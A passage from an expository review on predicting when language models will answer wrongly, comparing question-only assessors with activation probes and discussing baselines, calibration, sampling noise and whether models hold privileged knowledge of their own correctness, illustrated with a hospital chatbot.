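For example, the hospital's supplier might switch between two versions of the chatbot without telling anyone, and only one of them might be good at drug interactions. The activations could show which version is running, but the patient's question couldn't, however carefully it was analyzed, because it is the same for both. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a related point about self-prediction, noting that an external observer can't recover a model's simulated response from the prompt. An observer with a copy of the weights could recover it by running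 the copy.

Labels from past questions partly compensate for not having the weights, because they show how this particular chatbot behaves. With enough labels, a predictor could learn the chatbot's success rate on every kind of question. But a few thousand labels help much less with a question unlike any the hospital has marked.

### Measuring what activations add

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the data processing inequality but argue that probes should not estimate mutual information. If every sentence were assigned its own whole number, those numbers would have as much mutual information with grammar as BERT's activations do, but they would be far less useful.

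*Conditional probing* trains two probes, one on a baseline alone, such as the identity of each word, and one on the baseline and the activations together. The difference in their performance estimates how much usable information the activations add. A more common approach is to train a probe on the activations alone and compare its score with the baseline's, but this can overstate or understate what the activations add.

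A probe might detect successful recall on hard questions but be unable to tell the remaining hard questions from easy ones. In this example, it flags 100 of the 800 questions, and the chatbot gets 90% of those right. Of the other 700, the chatbot gets 390 right, or about 56%. Adding the flag to a baseline that uses only whether a question is easy or hard improves the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.09. Comparing the probe directly with the baseline would hide this benefit, because the probe alone scores 0.227, much worse than the baseline. A probe that reads only difficulty from the activations scores 0.15 alone, well ahead of the constant guess at 0.24, but adds nothing to a baseline that already includes difficulty.

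Information about parts of speech had seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while information that depended on context lasted much longer. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) found in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that activations that detect errors well by themselves may add little to information from the output.

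The result depends on the baseline, and a weak one makes activations look better than they are. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting each probe's score between a floor, which is what a stated set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input can predict. The scores are values of R², the share of the outcome's variance that a predictor explains. In the hospital example, R² is 1 − (Brier score)/0.24. If difficulty is the floor and nothing in the question predicts the label beyond difficulty and recall, the floor is 0.375 and the ceiling is 0.625. A probe with a Brier score of 0.12 has an R² of 0.5, so it has achieved half of the possible improvement:

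(0.5 − 0.375)/(0.625 − 0.375) = 0.5

Garg applied the floor to several published probes. One set predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that used only short fragments of the conversation's text reached 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high accuracy can't show whether the chatbot represents the attributes internally.

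### Randomness in the answer

Unlike activations recorded before the first word, an answer can carry information that is not in the question or the weights, because a language model usually chooses each word at random, using probabilities it has computed. The randomness doesn't depend on the question or the weights, so the data processing inequality doesn't rule out new information in the answer. Activations recorded after the first word can carry it too, since they depend on the words already chosen.

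Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let A(x, ε) be the model's mark on question x with random draw ε. Then

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x[Var_ε(A)]

The term Var_x(E_ε[A]) comes from some questions being harder than others, and E_x[Var_ε(A)] comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Until the chatbot starts writing, no predictor can have an expected Brier score lower than E_x[Var_ε(A)], even with the weights and unlimited computing power. If the 90% and 10% in the hospital example are the chances of success on each attempt, that limit is 0.09.

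The figures could also arise if the chatbot always picks the most probable word. It would then give the same answer every time it was asked the same question, and "90%" would mean that it always fails on the same tenth of the questions and succeeds on the rest. Someone with the weights and a perfect knowledge of pharmacology could then score 0 by running a copy in advance. The hospital can tell the two cases apart by asking each question several times under the settings it uses with patients.

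The size of the random part depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model chooses less probable words. Wang measured both parts for differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the variation came from random draws at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total was similar. Comparing models in pairs cancels out the question difficulty they share, so random draws would probably account for a smaller part of a single model's variation.

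However, a predictor can't reach the score of 0 in the table just by reading the answer. If it knows no pharmacology, it can use only indirect signs in the text, such as hedging. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the answer contains much less usable information for that predictor than for a pharmacist.

### When more information hurts

An ideal predictor outputs the true probability of success given everything in its information set. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that adding information never makes an ideal forecast worse on average. This holds for any strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, where a forecaster can optimise the average score only by stating the true probabilities. If the new information ever changes the forecast, the average score improves.

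For the Brier score, the improvement equals the average squared change in the prediction. Learning about recall raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.9 on 100 of the 800 questions and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 on 300:

(100 × 0.6² + 300 × 0.2²)/800 = 0.06

The average squared error drops from 0.15 to 0.09. The guarantee applies to this average, not to each question. When recall fails but the chatbot gets a hard question right by luck, lowering the prediction from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the squared error from 0.49 to 0.81.

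A real predictor must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of labels, and extra information can make its estimates worse. One cause is overfitting, in which a predictor learns chance patterns in its training data. If a probe reads 4,000 activations per question and has only 200 marked questions, a simple weighted sum can usually match all 200 labels, even if the labels are random. If the probe then predicts 0 or 1 on new questions and is wrong on 20% of them, its Brier score is 0.20. The hospital would do better with the two-number rule based on difficulty, which scores 0.15.

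Pimentel and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, a method that gives each word the same set of numbers in every context. By the data processing inequality, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's numbers. Yet their estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set.

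In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) varied the amount of training data. When a probe had very few examples of grammatical relations, it made worse predictions using activations from BERT and similar models than using only how common each relation was. With more examples, the activations helped. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information. The bound is larger for more complex sets of predictors and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many marked questions.

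A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and more data of the same kind won't fix it. Garg trained a text classifier on true and false statements comparing two numbers. It was 97% to 99% accurate on these because the wording of the numbers revealed the label. On statements about Spanish–English translation it was 49% accurate, no better than chance. Probes trained on activations for the same number statements were 97% accurate on the translations. Here the shortcut was in the text, and the activations contained something more general, so a larger information set isn't always more fragile.

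A predictor can still learn shortcuts from activations. Suppose the supplier updates the chatbot, and the pattern that used to indicate recall no longer does. The chatbot now gets 30% of the hard questions right whether or not the pattern appears, but the predictor keeps giving 0.9 when it does and 0.1 when it doesn't. Its Brier score rises to 0.21. Using the activations used to improve the score by 0.06 but now worsens it by the same amount, so the hospital would be better off without them. It will find this out only if it keeps marking some of the replies.

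The score can also fall when the predictor still works. Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data in which random error hid more of the real differences between studies. The R² of a probe on one model's activations fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe achieved about the same share of the possible improvement as before. After an update, the hospital should therefore also retrain a question-only baseline on newly marked questions. If adding the old probe's predictions no longer improves that baseline, the hospital should retrain or drop the probe.

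## How well can failures be predicted from the input alone?

An assessor that reads only the question can give its estimate before the subject model runs, and it is a natural baseline for judging probes. How well it predicts depends on how the developer describes the questions and how much new questions resemble old ones.

### Building an assessor

The hospital could build an assessor in five steps.

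1. Run the chatbot on a set of test questions, with the settings it uses for patients, and store the answers.
2. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Describe each question with a list of numbers, its features.
4. Fit a classifier that turns the features into a probability that the chatbot will be right.
5. Choose a threshold using a separate set of marked questions.

For the fourth step, let p_i be question i, f(p_i) its features and z_i its mark. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues choose the classifier h that minimises

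Σ ℓ(h(f(p_i)), z_i)

over the training questions. The loss ℓ grows as the predicted probability moves away from the mark.

Suppose the hospital uses two features: the level of medical knowledge a question requires, k, from 0 to 5, and the number of drugs it names, d. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, might arrive at

probability of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^−(4 − 0.8k − 0.5d))

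The warfarin question has k = 2 and d = 2, so its probability is 0.80 and the chatbot may answer. A question with k = 4 and d = 3 gets 0.33 and goes to the nurse. Because k and d are the assessor's only features, it gives the same probability to any two questions that share them, however much the questions differ in other ways.

Early assessors for language models used features nearly as simple as these. *Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) studied 26 models, including four versions of GPT-3, on tasks such as converting dates to a single format. It described each piece of text by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained an @ sign or began with a digit. The classifier was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the prompts into groups by checking one feature at a time, and the forest combines the trees' predictions.

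On the GPT-3 results, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.916. The probability that GPT-3 gave to its own output had an AUROC of 0.929, but this probability is available only after GPT-3 has run. The gap in Brier score was wider, with 0.135 for the assessor and 0.110 for GPT-3's own probability (lower is better). Most of that gap came from the assessor's poor calibration. Zhou and colleagues thought that adjusting its probabilities afterwards could reduce this.

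In the experiment where refusing every task with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures, the assessor refused 5,340 prompts, about a fifth of the total. GPT-3 had answered 226 of them correctly, or 4.2%, which is at least four times the rate the assessor's estimates implied. Refusing these prompts was still worthwhile, but a user who relied on the 1% figure would have underestimated the number of correct answers lost.

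The AUROC of 0.916 is also partly due to the design of the test. The prompts contained between zero and ten worked examples, and GPT-3 did much better with more of them. The features covered the examples too, so the assessor's predictions could depend on how many there were. Some of its success therefore came from differences in the number of examples, which would not help it compare two prompts with the same number.

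### Text, embeddings and rated demands

Features designed for dates and email addresses don't help with pharmacology questions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that would mean the same thing on any written task. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 for none to "5+" for very high. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

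Roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, so level 4 corresponds to one in a thousand. The same question can have different levels for different abilities. One of the researchers' examples is a psychological test about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a question with four equally plausible options and close to 100 for a good open-ended question.

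GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. A much smaller model's ratings agreed less well and gave moderately worse predictions, so the quality of the features depends on the model that produces them. GPT-4o also wrote out its reasoning before giving a rating, so it may sometimes have solved the question first. This is legitimate, because GPT-4o could do the same with a new question.

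Zhou and colleagues then built three assessors for each of 15 subject models:

- **Raw text.** They further trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, to read the question and predict the subject's mark.
- **Embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of the words in each question, using an older method called GloVe, and fitted a random forest.
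- **Rated demands.** They fitted a random forest to the 18 ratings and unguessability.

They tested each assessor on new questions from tasks it had trained on, then on tasks left out of its training, and then on entire benchmarks left out of its training. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate subject models.

| Test questions | Measure | Raw text | Embeddings | Rated demands |
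|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| | Calibration error | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration error | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On familiar tasks, rankings of questions based on the ratings were no better than those based on raw text, though the ratings gave more accurate probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks, the ratings gave better rankings. The embedding assessor did slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because words that accompanied success in the training benchmarks did not do so elsewhere. A rating of 4 for logical reasoning is more likely to mean the same thing across benchmarks.

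The assessors in *100 instances is all you need* mostly relied on embeddings, and all of them did worse on unfamiliar data. Pacchiardi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict. But with the same models, questions and type of classifier, replacing GloVe embeddings with ratings raised the AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.48 to 0.75, so at least some of the apparent unpredictability came from the features. How much is uncertain, because GloVe is weaker than the best embeddings in the 2024 experiments.

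The averages combine subject models with very different scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reports the scores for each model. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and the drop was about as large for the other large reasoning models.

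Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons for the losses. The 63 tasks cover only some combinations of demands, and very few questions are hard enough to challenge the best subjects. The second reason is more serious now, because the strongest subject was a version of o1 from December 2024 and current models are far more capable. An assessor for a current model would need harder questions to learn from, and probably rubrics that go past level 5.

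The researchers' choice of questions may also have made failures easier to predict. They removed about 12% of the questions because two AI graders did not both confidently agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. GPT-4o was the most predictable subject on familiar tasks for all three assessors, perhaps partly because of this filter. A hospital couldn't use the same filter, because it can't drop a patient's question just because the answer would be hard to mark.

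### Prediction within one exam

*PredictaBoard* is a harder test in one respect, because an assessor learns from a single benchmark of exam-style questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues collected results for 41 language models on 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions. They also had results for 38 of the models on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions, which served as unfamiliar data.

Each model had 12 assessors, one for each combination of four ways of turning text into numbers and three classifiers. The text methods ranged from counting short sequences of words to using OpenAI's embeddings. In total, there were 492 pairs of model and assessor. None of the assessors used activations.

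Most assessors did only slightly better or worse than guessing. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler score near 0.15 (a constant guess would get 0). The richest text embeddings did best for accurate models, but for inaccurate models they gave worse Winkler scores than simple word counts, which suggests overfitting.

The best pairs could accept a large share of the questions when 20% error was tolerated, but that share fell sharply at 10% and stayed low at 5%. At stricter tolerances, every pair could accept almost none.

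Keeping error to 20% is less impressive than it sounds, because the most accurate model was already wrong on only 25% of the questions. A perfect predictor for that model could accept 94% of the questions at 20% error, 83% at 10% and 79% at 5%. We can estimate how far an imperfect predictor falls short by assuming that its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

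| Tolerated error | Perfect predictor accepts | AUROC of 0.84 | AUROC of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| 10% | 83% | 65% | 24% |
| 5% | 79% | 39% | 3% |

Whether a failure predictor has an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.84 hardly matters to a user who tolerates 20% error. But in a hospital that tolerates only 5%, a chatbot can answer two in five questions with the 0.84 predictor and almost none with the 0.70 one.

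The accepted shares were lower on BIG-Bench Hard, and calibration worsened most. Some of the drop may come from a change of model. GPT-4o was the model in the best pair on MMLU-Pro at 20% error, but it had no BIG-Bench Hard results, so comparing the best pair on each benchmark changes the model as well as the questions.

### Why the scores differ so much

Rated demands gave an AUROC of 0.84 in one experiment, and embeddings gave 0.7 at best in another. Most of this gap is more likely due to the mixture of questions than to rated demands being far better than embeddings, since even the GloVe embeddings reached 0.81 on familiar tasks in the General Scales experiment.

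GPT-4o got 27% right on one General Scales benchmark, about chemistry, and 99% on another, about calculating dates, so an assessor could do well by recognising which benchmark a question came from. MMLU-Pro also covers different subjects, but its questions are much more alike in format and purpose.

A broad label, such as a question's topic, can help a lot in predicting failures. Suppose half of the questions to the hospital's chatbot are about opening hours and half are about drugs, and the chatbot gets 90% of the opening-hours questions right but only 40% of the drug questions.

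A predictor that used only the topic would give each question a score of 0.9 or 0.4, and its AUROC would be 0.77. That is higher than the average for rated demands on new benchmarks. But it would not help a nurse decide which of ten drug questions to leave to the chatbot, because it would give all ten the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

A manager deciding which topics the chatbot should handle needs to compare topics, while the nurse needs to compare questions within one topic. Anyone who reports an AUROC for a mixed set of tasks should therefore also report one for each kind of task.

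### Shared difficulty and individual quirks

Assessors learn in large part which questions are hard for models in general. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou and colleagues gave an assessor the prompt along with the subject model's identity and size. When they removed the identity and size, the AUROC fell only from about 0.92 to 0.87. The 26 subject models belonged to only three families, so this result probably overstates how often the same questions are hard for unrelated models.

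An assessor trained on one model's marks can learn that model's peculiarities, but only if the assessor's input features reflect them. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi and colleagues examined one of their best pairs, GPT-4o and an assessor that used OpenAI's embeddings. They looked at the assessor's worst mistakes, the five wrong answers with the highest predicted chance of success and the five right answers with the lowest. The questions GPT-4o unexpectedly got wrong were short, and many looked straightforward. The ones it unexpectedly got right were very long, and many were about law or engineering.

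Ten examples can't establish a pattern, but these are consistent with an assessor that had learned which questions look hard. The researchers concluded that its estimates were reasonable and attributed the prediction errors to the subject model. This doesn't help the hospital much, because a nurse is least likely to catch failures on questions that look easy.

For some broad weaknesses, an assessor can easily tell from the input whether a question is affected. If the chatbot often misread photographs of pill packets, for example, the assessor could check whether a question depended on a picture. The usefulness of this check would depend on how many questions need a picture, because a feature that nearly every question shares can't separate successes from failures.

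The effect of a small change in wording is harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that such changes can make the same model give very different results. Two wordings of the warfarin question would have the same topic and demand ratings, so the assessor would give them nearly the same estimate, even if the chatbot got one right and the other wrong.

### When the model changes

The marks used to train an assessor describe the model whose answers were marked. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 41% of the General Scales questions correctly, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered 71% correctly. An assessor trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks would give estimates averaging about 41%, which is 30 percentage points too low for GPT-4o.

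If a new model is better at everything, the old assessor may still rank questions well, and the developer can correct its probabilities with a modest number of new marks. An uneven improvement is harder to correct for. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training models to reason at length improved their logical reasoning and their ability to pick out relevant information. After an upgrade that added such training, an old assessor would keep sending the nurse reasoning problems that the new chatbot could solve.

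Building a new assessor for each version of a model means generating and marking thousands of answers every time. *100 instances is all you need*, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, proposes a method that requires marking a new model only on a small reference set. They train one shared assessor on the results of many older models. Its input is the features of the question, f(p_i), and the list of model m_j's marks on the reference set, g(m_j).

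This assessor works for commercial models whose makers don't publish their size or design, unlike an assessor that uses those details. The researchers tested it on results from 30 models in HELM-Lite, a public collection of benchmarks, and on OpenAI models' answers to 22 sets of reasoning problems. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods they tried.

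The method predicts a new model's failures from how older models with similar marks behaved. It should therefore work best when the new model resembles earlier ones, and a weakness that no earlier model had would be hard to predict.

A hundred marks also give only a rough estimate of accuracy, especially on individual topics. If the hospital's new chatbot gets 80 out of 100 reference questions right, the margin of error on its overall accuracy is about 8 percentage points, which is small enough for the hospital to notice a large fall. But if the questions cover ten topics equally, each topic has only ten questions and a margin of about 25 points. The new chatbot could have become much worse at drug interactions without the hospital being able to tell.

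## Do activations reveal the model's own state or only the question's difficulty?

An assessor that reads only the question can predict failures fairly well on familiar kinds of task. A probe needs access to the model's internals, so it should predict better than such an assessor to justify that access. Several published probes predict correctness before the model has written a word, but it is much less clear how much of their success comes from the particular model's state and how much from features of the question that any good reader could notice.

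### Training a correctness probe

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. A developer building a probe has to decide which token and layer to read, how to label the examples, and what classifier to train.

Most probes that work before the answer read the activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but written nothing. Other probes read the activations at the first token of the answer, or average them over many tokens as the model writes.

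The best layer is hard to guess in advance, so developers usually train a probe on each layer and compare the results. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) did this for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found that layers 14 and 16, near the middle of the network, were among the best on all three datasets. Developers should use validation data to choose the layer, because trying 33 layers and reporting the highest test score will overstate how well the probe works.

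As with an assessor, the labels are the marks on the subject model's own answers. Afzal and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each question had one answer and one mark.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression. The hospital's assessor used it with two features, but here the features are thousands of activations, each with its own weight. Training adjusts these weights to fit the marks and leaves the language model unchanged. Afzal and colleagues instead used a small neural network, which can combine activations in more complicated ways.

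### Probes before and during the answer

Afzal and colleagues used mathematics problems from AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competition problems). For each subject model, they selected equal numbers of problems it got right and wrong, so guessing would score 50%. They trained each probe on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 1,000. For comparison, they trained a similar classifier on BERT's representation of the prompt, which contains no information from the subject model.

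| Subject model | Problems | BERT baseline | Probe before the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| | Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| | Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| | Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| | Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% |

The probe was more accurate than BERT in all six comparisons. But three of the gaps are 3 percentage points or less, and with 1,000 test problems, gaps that small could easily be chance. BERT is also far smaller than the two subject models and handles mathematics poorly, so a stronger text model might identify more of the hard problems from their text.

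Afzal and colleagues then trained probes on partly written solutions. For Llama on the Olympiad problems, the probe's accuracy was 76.4% before the first word and 75.9% at the end of the solution. They suggest that the model encodes the important information early. Alternatively, the probe may mostly detect the difficulty of the problem, which stays the same however much the model writes.

On AQuA, the Llama probe improved from 60.0% to 69.4% over the course of the solution, but by the end the model has stated its answer, so the later result is not a forecast. The text can also reveal errors. When Mistral got an AQuA problem wrong, it often wrote that the question or its answer options must contain a mistake, and the BERT baseline improved from 60.1% to 71.8% as more of the solution became visible.

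In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests on activations from the first token of the answer to predict whether six models answered general-knowledge and exam questions correctly. They reported an accuracy of about 75%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the predictor for Llama 3 8B was 75.9% accurate, but always predicting a correct answer would have been 69.9% accurate. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gain was much larger, from 56.7% to 78.2%.

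Liu and colleagues compared their probes with this constant guess and with asking the model how confident it was. Neither comparison shows what a classifier could have learned from the question. The exam questions were also multiple-choice, so the first token may be the letter of the chosen answer, and activations there can reveal that answer.

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes Gnosis, a system that reads the model's activations and attention patterns throughout the answer. Attention patterns record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters to subject models that have 1.7 to 20 billion. On mathematics, trivia and academic questions, it predicted correctness better than AI judges many times its size, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also worked on unfinished answers without further training, so a developer could use it to stop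 a failing attempt early.

Beating a large judge is useful in practice because Gnosis takes so little compute to run, but it is weaker evidence that the activations contain information unavailable to an outside observer. Gnosis was trained on answers marked right or wrong, while a general-purpose judge has to assess each answer without that training. A text classifier trained on the same marks might also have beaten the judge.

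### A small encoder that sees only the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built a baseline that uses only the question. They used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B, which is about 350 times larger than sBERT, would answer correctly. The encoder received nothing from Llama and is too small to store many of the answers itself.

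This question-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the five other datasets. Earlier work reported scores above 0.80 for probes on datasets like these, and Seo and colleagues argue that much of that performance came from information in the questions. They describe three main shortcuts.

ParaRel's questions fall into 31 groups, such as those about the field a person works in. Llama got nearly everything right in some groups and nearly everything wrong in others. A predictor can therefore do very well by recognising the group, without detecting whether Llama knows about the person being asked about.

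**Question type.** A model that guesses will be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never on questions about dates. On Mintaka, another factual dataset, Llama correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of questions with numerical answers.

ParaRel includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, but its answer key lists only "physics". Bernoulli was also a mathematician, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong even though it is correct. If this happens often with questions about people's fields, a predictor can learn to predict failure on any question of that kind.

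A hospital should distinguish among the three, although Seo and colleagues treat them all as ways of exploiting a benchmark. If its chatbot is worse at drug interactions than at opening hours, a predictor can legitimately use the topic, which is known before the chatbot runs and will stay useful as long as patients ask about the same topics. But a predictor that has learned where the answer key is incomplete predicts the graders' mistakes. Its score would fall if someone corrected the key, and it would send good answers to the nurse.

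Seo and colleagues tested how much the results depended on these shortcuts by removing some question types and using domains absent from training. Their probe was a small neural network that read Llama's activations just before the answer.

| Test | Question-only AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
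| Mintaka, all questions | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no yes-or-no or numerical questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| Explain, familiar domains | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, the probe lost about half of its advantage over chance when the domains were new, so it too had probably relied in part on recognising domains. But the question-only baseline lost even more, so the probe's lead over it doubled. On Explain, where the model writes a free-form account of a person or thing and a single factual error counts as failure, the probe's lead instead shrank by more than half.

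Seo and colleagues also tried a much simpler signal. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This number can hold very little information about a question's topic. On familiar ParaRel domains its AUROC was 0.69, far below the probe's, but on new domains it scored 0.73 and the probe 0.70. It also beat the probe on new Mintaka domains. A hospital that expects unfamiliar questions may therefore do better with a simple signal that holds too little information for a predictor to learn the shortcuts.

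### Can subtraction isolate the model's contribution?

Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtracting the question-only score from the probe's score. They justify this by assuming that the two contributions roughly add up:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model)

where A is a score such as AUROC. Taken literally, this can't be right, since two useless predictors with an AUROC of 0.5 each would add up to a perfect 1. The difference between the scores is still worth knowing. It shows how far the probe beats this particular baseline on this particular test, but it doesn't measure an amount of information inside the model.

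The earlier example of 800 marked questions, half easy and half hard, shows the problem. A predictor that uses only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.81, while one that also detects from the activations whether recall succeeded scores 0.89, a lead of 0.08. If the hospital tests both on only the 400 hard questions, difficulty no longer separates the questions, so the first predictor drops to 0.50, while the second scores 0.86. The lead is now 0.36, although the chatbot and its recall signal are the same.

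Testing on new domains has a similar effect, because it removes the pattern the baseline relied on. Seo and colleagues interpret the probe's larger lead on ParaRel as a sign that it relies more on the model's own information once the shortcuts are gone. The lead could equally have grown because the baseline got worse while the probe used the same information as before.

The probe's measured advantage also depends on the choice of score. When Seo and colleagues removed comparison questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts, the probe's AUROC was 0.18 higher than the question-only baseline's, but its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points higher.

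Seo and colleagues assume that the small encoder captures the same general features of a question as Llama does. It can probably distinguish history from science. It is much less likely to encode that one eighteenth-century mathematician is famous and another obscure, and Llama's activations may reflect that difference. If a probe detected fame from Llama's activations, that would count as information about Llama's own state, even though any other large model could have supplied it.

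The baseline can also learn from Llama's graded answers that Llama is bad at history, but not whether Llama can answer a particular history question when it fails on most of the others.

Training a predictor on the question's features and the activations together, as Hewitt and colleagues did in their work on conditional probing, avoids assuming that scores are additive. It doesn't fix a weak encoder, so the baseline still has to represent the question about as well as the subject model does.

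### Reading the question with another model

*Privileged knowledge* is information about a model's correctness that is present in the model's activations but that an outside observer can't recover from the question. An observer with a copy of the model could recompute the activations from the question, so the definition depends on which observer we mean.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* shows that an experiment can easily miss this distinction. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's activations and found that the model could predict those labels from a few examples, which they took as evidence of introspection. A simple classifier did as well or better using only the input's *layer-0* representation, the numbers assigned to each token before the network processes it. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' predictions were barely better than always giving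 the same answer.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a much more capable outside observer. The experiment involved three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, the researchers trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of Qwen and Gemma as those models read the same question. The training labels for every probe recorded whether Llama had answered correctly. If Llama's activations carry privileged knowledge, the probe that reads them should predict Llama's correctness more accurately than the others.

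On the full test sets, a model's own activations were mostly no better at predicting its failures than those of another model of similar size given the same questions. On the three sets of factual questions, Gemma's own activations had a small advantage of about 0.02 in AUROC, but Llama's and Qwen's had none. On the two sets of mathematics problems, no model's own activations had a clear advantage.

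Ashuach and colleagues argue that this result could hide a private signal. Pairs of the three models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma knows an answer, they will usually reveal whether Llama does too. A probe on Gemma's activations could then match one on Llama's, even if each model had a private signal about itself.

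They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On the factual questions, each model's own activations now beat the other models' activations in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, a model's own activations still had no advantage.

The paper reports a factual advantage of about 5%, measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. When the experiment was extended to include a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the AUROC gains for the original three models were only 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers, and reached 0.08 at the best layer. Qwen-3-32B showed an advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

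The absolute scores are also low. The reported gains and percentages imply that the models' own probes averaged an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the questions where the models disagreed, which is too low to be of much use to a hospital. Ashuach and colleagues expected scores to drop on these questions, because models tend to disagree near the limit of what they know.

### Does the disagreement test work?

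Testing only on disagreements turns the help that an outside probe gets from shared successes into a handicap. On these questions, the subject is wrong whenever the outside model is right, so a signal that the outside model will answer correctly leads the probe to predict success when the subject fails.

This can be very misleading. In an extreme case, chatbots A and B might each get half of their questions right and agree on 80% of them, while A's activations perfectly predict whether A will be right and B's activations provide no information.

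| Activations used to predict B's correctness | AUROC on all questions | AUROC where A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.80 | 0 |
| B's | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the questions where the models disagree, B's activations predict B better than A's activations do, by 0.50, even though B's activations contain no information. A's activations are also better at predicting A. Both models therefore appear to have privileged knowledge, although only A does.

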